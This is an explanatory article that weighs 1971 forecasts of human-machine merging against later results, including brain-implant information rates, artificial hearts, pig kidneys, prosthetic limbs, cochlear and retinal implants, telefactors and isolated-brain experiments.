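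Researchers often compare brain-computer interfaces by their information transfer rate, the amount of information a link carries in a given time. If a user chooses among N equally likely options and the system gets a fraction P of the choices right, each selection carries

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)] bits.

The first term is what a perfect selection would carry. The other two subtract for errors, assuming that every wrong option is equally likely.

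Suppose a user has 32 options, enough for the alphabet and some punctuation, and the system is 90% accurate. Without errors, each selection would carry 5 bits. Errors reduce this to about 4.04 bits, so 20 selections a minute give about 81 bits a minute.

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user, reached about 8 bits a second (480 a minute) with a cursor in 2024, even though many of the implant's threads had slipped out of his brain in the first weeks. Neuralink uses a slightly different formula that subtracts wrong selections from right ones, but it gives 79 bits a minute instead of 81 in the example above, so the comparison is fair.

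A 2019 study of 17 languages found that ordinary speech carries an average of about 39 bits a second. If that corresponds to 150 words a minute, Harrell's 56 words a minute carry about 15 bits a second.

| Link | Approximate bits per minute |
|---|---|
| Example with 32 options | 81 |
| Arbaugh's cursor | 480 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 870 |
| Ordinary speech | 2,340 |

The figures for speech are rougher than the others because the language model supplies some of the information in Harrell's sentences, but the ranking is clear. The best of these implants is about ten times as fast as the example and a little over a third as fast as talking.

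### Would a faster link let people keep up with AI?

Elon Musk, Neuralink's founder, argues that people will need such links to keep pace with AI because they exchange information with computers too slowly. *Time* made a similar complaint in its 1974 article on Pinneo, which called keyboards and punched tape slow and cumbersome.

Others have recommended merging as an answer to intelligent machines. In 2002 the British engineer Kevin Warwick connected the nerves of his arm to a computer and used the link to move a robot hand 3,400 miles away. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* presents this as a step towards his larger hope that people could become cyborgs and outwit superintelligent machines. According to Times Higher Education's *Now monkeys control robots*, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks thought people need not worry about machines taking over because the two would merge.

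Rorvik expected people and machines to merge, but he doesn't seem to have argued that people must do so to avoid being left behind. That argument doesn't appear in any of the later accounts of his book.

Musk's argument assumes that the connection is what slows people down. For someone who can speak, today's implants would be slower than talking. Implants may well overtake speech eventually, but the brain itself is then likely to be the limit. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, across tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. They suggested that a telephone would serve Musk just as well as an implant. Their figure is lower than the one for speech above partly because they leave out more of what a listener could predict.

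Sending information from a computer to the brain raises the same problem. A language model can already write faster than anyone can read, and sending its words straight into the brain would not make them easier to understand. No implant has carried ideas that a person has not yet put into words, and even the imagined speech that the Stanford team decoded was made of words. A defender of Musk could reply that a link might do this, which would be a real advance.

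Delgado was still sceptical at 90. When Horgan asked him about plans to download new languages or skills into the brain, he answered that learning means slowly changing connections that are already there. "I don't think you can do that suddenly," he said.

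## Artificial organs, limbs, senses and remote-controlled machines

Few people have an implant that reads their brain activity, but millions live with a replacement for some other part of the body. Many kinds of replacement were already in use in 1971. The cover of Rorvik's book advertised "The Medical Cyborg", and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction applies the term to anyone with a pacemaker or an artificial limb. Later accounts of the book don't record how far Rorvik expected such devices to advance, so most of the forecasts below come from doctors and engineers of the time.

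### What existed in 1971

Arne Larsson, a Swede, received the first implanted pacemaker in 1958. He had 26 pacemakers in his lifetime and outlived the surgeon and the engineer responsible for the first. Dialysis machines, which clean the blood outside the body, were keeping kidney patients alive for years. Soviet engineers had built an artificial hand that responded to muscle signals. In 1969 Denton Cooley, a surgeon in Houston, implanted a complete artificial heart in Haskell Karp. It kept Karp alive for 64 hours, until a donor heart arrived, but he died soon after the transplant.

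NASA had also considered replacing organs in healthy people. In the early 1960s it paid Hamilton Standard, a division of United Aircraft, to study the kind of cyborgs that Clynes and Kline had proposed. Rosenfeld (1964) reported in a *Life* article, *The Last Barrier Is Man Himself*, that even some of the boldest researchers in space medicine thought the idea unworkable and repugnant. The study's final report, *Engineering Man for Space*, covered drugs and hibernation as well as organs. Mullen (2010) writes in *Cyborg Astronaut Space Race Heats Up* that the report concluded nobody could yet replace an astronaut's heart, lungs or kidneys.

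Willem Kolff, who had built the first practical dialysis machine, reportedly found the study useful for his work on artificial organs. There is better evidence that NASA helped him with hardware. Kothari, Ahmad and Topaz, in *The NASA artificial heart driver*, describe an air-driven power source that the agency developed for his artificial heart, with adjustable pressure and some automatic control of blood flow. But Kolff didn't need NASA to give him the idea, since he had kept a dog alive on an artificial heart for about 90 minutes in 1957. Sharpe, in *The Human Parameter in Space Flight*, a NASA review of 1963, included pictures of artificial hearts from the Cleveland Clinic, where Kolff then worked. (It also had a picture of a "Cyborg Mouse", which carried the slow-release drug pump that Clynes and Kline had admired.)

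### Hearts

A heart beats about 100,000 times a day. An artificial one has to keep going for years without wearing out, damaging blood cells or letting blood stand still long enough to clot. It also has to balance the flow to the lungs against the flow to the rest of the body.

The American government's artificial heart programme began in the 1960s with $581,000. According to the Institute of Medicine, its aim was a totally implantable heart. But early designs, as described in Harding's *In Search of the Impossible Machine, the Artificial Heart*, used a compressor outside the body, which sent air along a line through the skin to inflate and deflate sacs that pumped the blood. The compressor was easy to repair, but the patient had to take it everywhere.

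One proposed solution was nuclear power. The U.S. Department of Energy sponsored a programme to develop a nuclear-powered heart, with help from Kolff's department at the University of Utah. No patient received one, although some people got plutonium-powered pacemakers.

A few years after Rorvik's book, Time's *The Modern Men of Parts* reported that a calf called Crocker had lived for 28 days with one of Kolff's hearts before a clot blocked the flow. The article expressed hope that people might someday live on such hearts too. In 1982 Barney Clark, a retired dentist, became the first to receive one as a permanent replacement. He lived for 112 days, connected by air hoses to a console the size of a washing machine. Scientific American's *The Artificial Heart* credits his device, the Jarvik-7, with proving that people could survive for extended periods on a heart of plastic and metal. It did,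 but strokes, bleeding and infections made those periods miserable for many patients.

Pumps that assist the patient's own heart have done much better. The usual kind draws blood from the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, and pushes it into the aorta. The right side of the heart still supplies the lungs, so the device doesn't have to balance two circuits, and the patient has some protection if the pump stops. In a trial published in 2001, 52% of patients with an early assist pump were alive after a year, compared with 25% of those treated with drugs. Newer pumps have a magnetically suspended rotor that hardly wears because it touches nothing.

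| Device | What it does | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Cooley's heart, 1969 | Replaces the heart | 64 hours, then a transplant |
| Jarvik-7, permanent use from 1982 | Replaces the heart | 10 to 620 days in five patients |
| AbioCor, from 2001 | Replaces the heart, with no tubes through the skin | 512 days at most |
| BiVACOR, from 2024 | Replaces the heart with a single spinning rotor | More than 100 days in one patient, then a transplant |
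| HeartMate 3 | Assists the left ventricle | 58% of patients alive after five years |

The comparison is a little unfair because surgeons generally reserve complete hearts for people whose hearts have failed on both sides. Complete hearts are also more useful as a bridge to a transplant than the table indicates. A device derived from the Jarvik-7 supported one Italian patient for nearly four years until a donor heart became available.

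The BiVACOR heart is the most promising of the recent designs. Its first five American patients each used it for less than a month while they waited for donor hearts. An Australian patient then went home with one and lived with it for more than 100 days before receiving a transplant in March 2025. American regulators have allowed its maker to treat 15 more people. The power cable still passes through the skin, and nobody has shown that the device can last for years in a patient, so the forecast of a permanent artificial heart has held only in part.

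### Kidneys

Healthy kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid from the blood each day and return nearly all of it, along with the substances the body needs. They also adjust the body's salts and acidity and make hormones. Dialysis does only some of this. Blood flows along one side of a thin membrane while a cleansing fluid flows along the other, and waste passes from the blood into the fluid. A typical patient has three sessions a week of about four hours each, and every session uses well over 100 litres of purified water.

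Dialysis has not become an implant mainly because of the water it uses. A device inside the body would have to clean and reuse a tiny amount of fluid, or work on some other principle. Its membrane would also have to stay free of clots and clogging for years, whereas a clinic can use a new filter. Time reported that Kolff's group was working on a portable model that would fit in a case the size of a large handbag. By 2010, according to Mullen, the smallest prototype was an extremely bulky belt. Seven patients tried a wearable kidney in a trial published in 2016, but the researchers stopped the trial early because of technical faults, including gas bubbles in the fluid.

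A team led from San Francisco and Nashville is trying a different design, in which blood pressure rather than a pump would push fluid through silicon filters. Living kidney cells would then recover the useful water and salts. The team has kept such cells alive inside pigs for a week, which is a good start but still far from a working kidney.

Pigs may supply whole organs sooner. Halacy's book mentioned kidney transplants from chimpanzees. One recipient, a teacher in New Orleans, lived for nine months after the operation in 1964. Pigs are easier to breed than chimpanzees, but human antibodies attack sugars on the surface of pig cells and can destroy a transplanted kidney within minutes. Gene editing removes those sugars. Breeders also add human genes that reduce clotting and rejection, and one company disables viruses embedded in the pigs' DNA.

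Surgeons in Boston gave the first such kidney to a living patient, Richard Slayman, in March 2024. He died about two months later, apparently of heart disease rather than rejection. Towana Looney's kidney worked for 130 days and Tim Andrews's for 271, then a record, before doctors had to remove them. Formal trials began in 2025. These results are already better than anything an implanted machine has achieved, but patients need powerful drugs to suppress their immune systems, and a human kidney usually lasts a decade or more.

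### Limbs

When a muscle contracts, it produces a small electrical signal that an electrode on the skin can detect. Someone who has lost a hand can therefore close an artificial one by tensing the muscles that used to bend the wrist, and open it by tensing the opposite muscles. The method works well for one movement at a time. But people who have lost a whole arm need more movements and have fewer muscles left to control them.

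Todd Kuiken, a doctor and engineer in Chicago, found a way to reuse the nerves that once served the missing limb:

1. A surgeon moves the cut ends of the arm's nerves to a muscle that no longer has much to do, such as part of the chest.
2. The nerves grow into it over several months.
3. When the patient tries to close the missing hand, part of the chest muscle twitches.
4. Electrodes on the skin detect the twitch, and the artificial hand closes.

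Jesse Sullivan, an electrical worker who had lost both arms, had this operation in 2002. He could then operate his prosthetic elbow and hand together by trying to move them, and he moved small blocks more than twice as well as he had with his old prosthetic arm. He also felt touches on his chest as if they were on his missing hand, because sensory nerves had grown there too.

Legs have now had a similar improvement. EBSCO's *Cyborg (cybernetic organism)* counts mind-controlled bionic legs among the field's significant advances, although the best-known ones read muscles and not the brain. In 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described seven people whose surgeons had reconnected pairs of muscles in the stump, so that one stretched when the other contracted, as in a natural leg. That restored some sense of where the foot was. Their top walking speed was 41% higher than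 that of seven people with ordinary amputations who used the same robotic leg. (Arms controlled directly from the brain remain experimental.)

The technology has improved faster than people's willingness to wear it. Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau reviewed 25 years of research in 2007 and found that, on average, 23% of adults and 35% of children gave up their electric arms. In a later Austrian survey, 44% of users overall had given up their artificial arms. Users complain about weight, heat and discomfort, and about having to watch a hand that can't feel. People with one good hand can also do most things without an artificial one.

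### Hearing and sight

The cochlear implant is the clearest success. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor divides it into bands by pitch. The processor sends the result by radio through the skin to as many as 22 electrodes in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. Nerves in the cochlea are arranged by pitch, so each electrode can represent a range of pitches.

When Time covered the subject, a Los Angeles institute had implanted stimulators in the ears of five patients. More than a million people have since received cochlear implants. Many can talk on the phone, and deaf children who get them early often learn to speak well. Music and noisy rooms are still difficult. Some deaf people object to the idea that they need repairing, since sign language already gives them a full language and a community.

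Sight is much harder to restore. In 1968 the British physiologist Giles Brindley placed 80 electrodes on the visual area of a blind woman's brain. When he stimulated them one at a time, about half made her see a small spot of light in a fixed position. Kolff's institute later got two blind patients to recognise patterns made of such spots. Kolff predicted that the perfected device would show blind people something like a picture on the scoreboard of the Houston Astrodome.

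Hearing and sight differ largely in how much detail they need. People can follow speech from a handful of pitch bands because speech is so redundant, but a picture made from a handful of dots is nearly useless. Adding electrodes doesn't solve this by itself, since currents from neighbouring electrodes spread and overlap.

Argus II, a retinal implant that European regulators approved in 2011 and American regulators in 2013, sent images from a camera to 60 electrodes on the retina. It let some blind people find a doorway or a plate, but rarely allowed them to read. About 350 people received one. Its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year, which left users without repairs or replacement parts. One of them, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in the New York subway when her implant beeped and stopped working permanently. If a pacemaker company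 went out of business, others could replace its patients' devices because pacemakers are fairly standard, but Argus users had no such alternative.

A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, does better. Surgeons place a chip two millimetres wide, with 378 light-sensitive pixels, under the part of the retina that age-related macular degeneration has destroyed. A camera on a pair of glasses projects an infrared image onto the chip, which turns the light into current without wires or a battery. In a trial published in October 2025, surgeons implanted it in 38 people. Of the 32 tested a year later, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart, and the average gain was 25.

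The trial had no control group, and the glasses can magnify the image, so part of the improvement comes from the zoom. The users' vision is also blurry and colourless. But most of them could read some letters or words at home, which no earlier implant had achieved for so many people. Kolff's forecast held in part. His scoreboard was a good guess at what the picture would look like, but he expected it to come from electrodes in the brain, and brain implants for sight are still being tested in small experiments.

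### Telefactors

General Electric developed telefactors that copied their operator's movements and also returned physical sensations to the operator. In *The Cyborg*, Caronia (2015) describes how the operator could feel an object's shape, or a scaled-down version of its weight, instead of reading numbers off a dial.

Caronia credits this material to *Brave New Baby*, another book Rorvik published in 1971, but the blurb of *As Man Becomes Machine* also lists telefactors. Either Rorvik covered the subject in both books or Caronia named the wrong one, so only the general topic can safely be attributed to *As Man Becomes Machine*. Caronia also mentions NASA "Space-Horse" limbs whose motors picked up electric signals from the brain. Moving a dot on a screen with brain signals was still news in 1974, so a brain-controlled walking machine at that time is very hard to believe.

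General Electric's machines were real. Its engineer Ralph Mosher built a four-legged walking truck for the US Army in the late 1960s. The operator sat inside the truck rather than controlling it remotely. He moved the front legs with his arms and the back legs with his own legs, and hydraulics pushed against his limbs whenever the truck's feet met resistance. The truck could climb over obstacles and push a jeep out of the mud. But the operator had to think about all four legs at every step, and was exhausted after about fifteen minutes.

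Hardiman, a powered suit that the company worked on from 1965 to 1971, was even more ambitious. It was supposed to lift 1,500 pounds while the wearer felt only 60. The engineers got one arm working, and it could lift about half the target weight. When they tried to run the whole suit, it made violent, uncontrolled movements, so they never let anyone operate it from inside with everything switched on.

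Force feedback probably made this harder. When the machine pushes back, the operator's arm gives way a little, and the machine copies that movement too. If the hydraulics respond late, each correction comes too late and can make the next error bigger. A suit with dozens of connected joints can start shaking in many ways. The suit itself also weighed 1,500 pounds, which made it dangerous to the person inside if it fell over.

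Telefactors proved far more useful in surgery. In the da Vinci system, on sale in the United States since 2000, a surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale. A computer filters out tremor. Surgeons used the system for about 2.7 million operations in 2024. For more than twenty years it sent back pictures but no sense of touch, so surgeons learned to judge force by watching the tissue stretch. The version introduced in 2024 added force feedback.

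The surgical robot is popular, but a trial with 471 rectal cancer patients, published in 2017, did not show that it reduces the need to switch to open surgery. Surgeons had to switch in 8% of cases with the robot and 12% with ordinary keyhole surgery, a difference small enough to be chance. Surgeons also don't often use telefactors to operate from far away. In 2001 Jacques Marescaux, operating from New York, removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg. The delay was only about 0.15 seconds, but a hospital still needs a surgical team beside the patient in case the connection fails.

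Elsewhere, remote workers now mostly supervise robots. In Manila, staff watch over robots that stock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. When a robot drops a bottle, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arm. The robot is then a telefactor in Rorvik's sense, though operators take over only about 4% of the time. Companies also record these sessions to train robots that need no operator. Rorvik's forecast of telefactors held up, but the giant walking machines that made them exciting in 1971 did not catch on.

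### Total prosthesis

Experiments on monkeys made total prosthesis seem less absurd around 1971. Robert White, the Cleveland surgeon whom Rorvik reported on, removed monkeys' brains and supplied them with blood from a machine or another animal. The brains continued to use oxygen and produce electrical activity. According to Kirkus Reviews, Halacy thought such brains could hear, but an electrical response to a sound shows only that a signal reached the brain.

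In 1970 White attached a monkey's head to another monkey's body. The animal woke, followed people with its eyes and tried to bite them. It could not move the body because nobody knew how to reconnect a severed spinal cord. None of the monkeys in these experiments lived more than a few days.

Progress since then has been slight. In 2019 researchers at Yale took 32 pigs' brains from a slaughterhouse, four hours after death, and pumped an artificial blood substitute through them for six hours. Many cells started working again, but the brains showed no coordinated electrical activity. The researchers had included drugs to prevent it, partly because they didn't want to risk creating a conscious brain outside a body. In 2023 a team in Texas used a pump to control the blood supply to anaesthetised pigs' brains separately from the rest of their bodies, for up to five hours, and brain activity hardly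 changed. Those brains were still inside living pigs and depended on the animals' lungs, livers and kidneys.

A machine would have to do that work too. Pumps can replace the heart for a few years and dialysis can partly replace the kidneys, but no device replaces the liver for long, and the brain also depends on hormones and on protection from infection. Even if engineers solved all of this, the person would still need to see, hear and act through links that carry far less information than the nerves they replaced. The forecast of total prosthesis has failed: after more than fifty years, nobody has kept an isolated brain both alive and demonstrably conscious for even a day.
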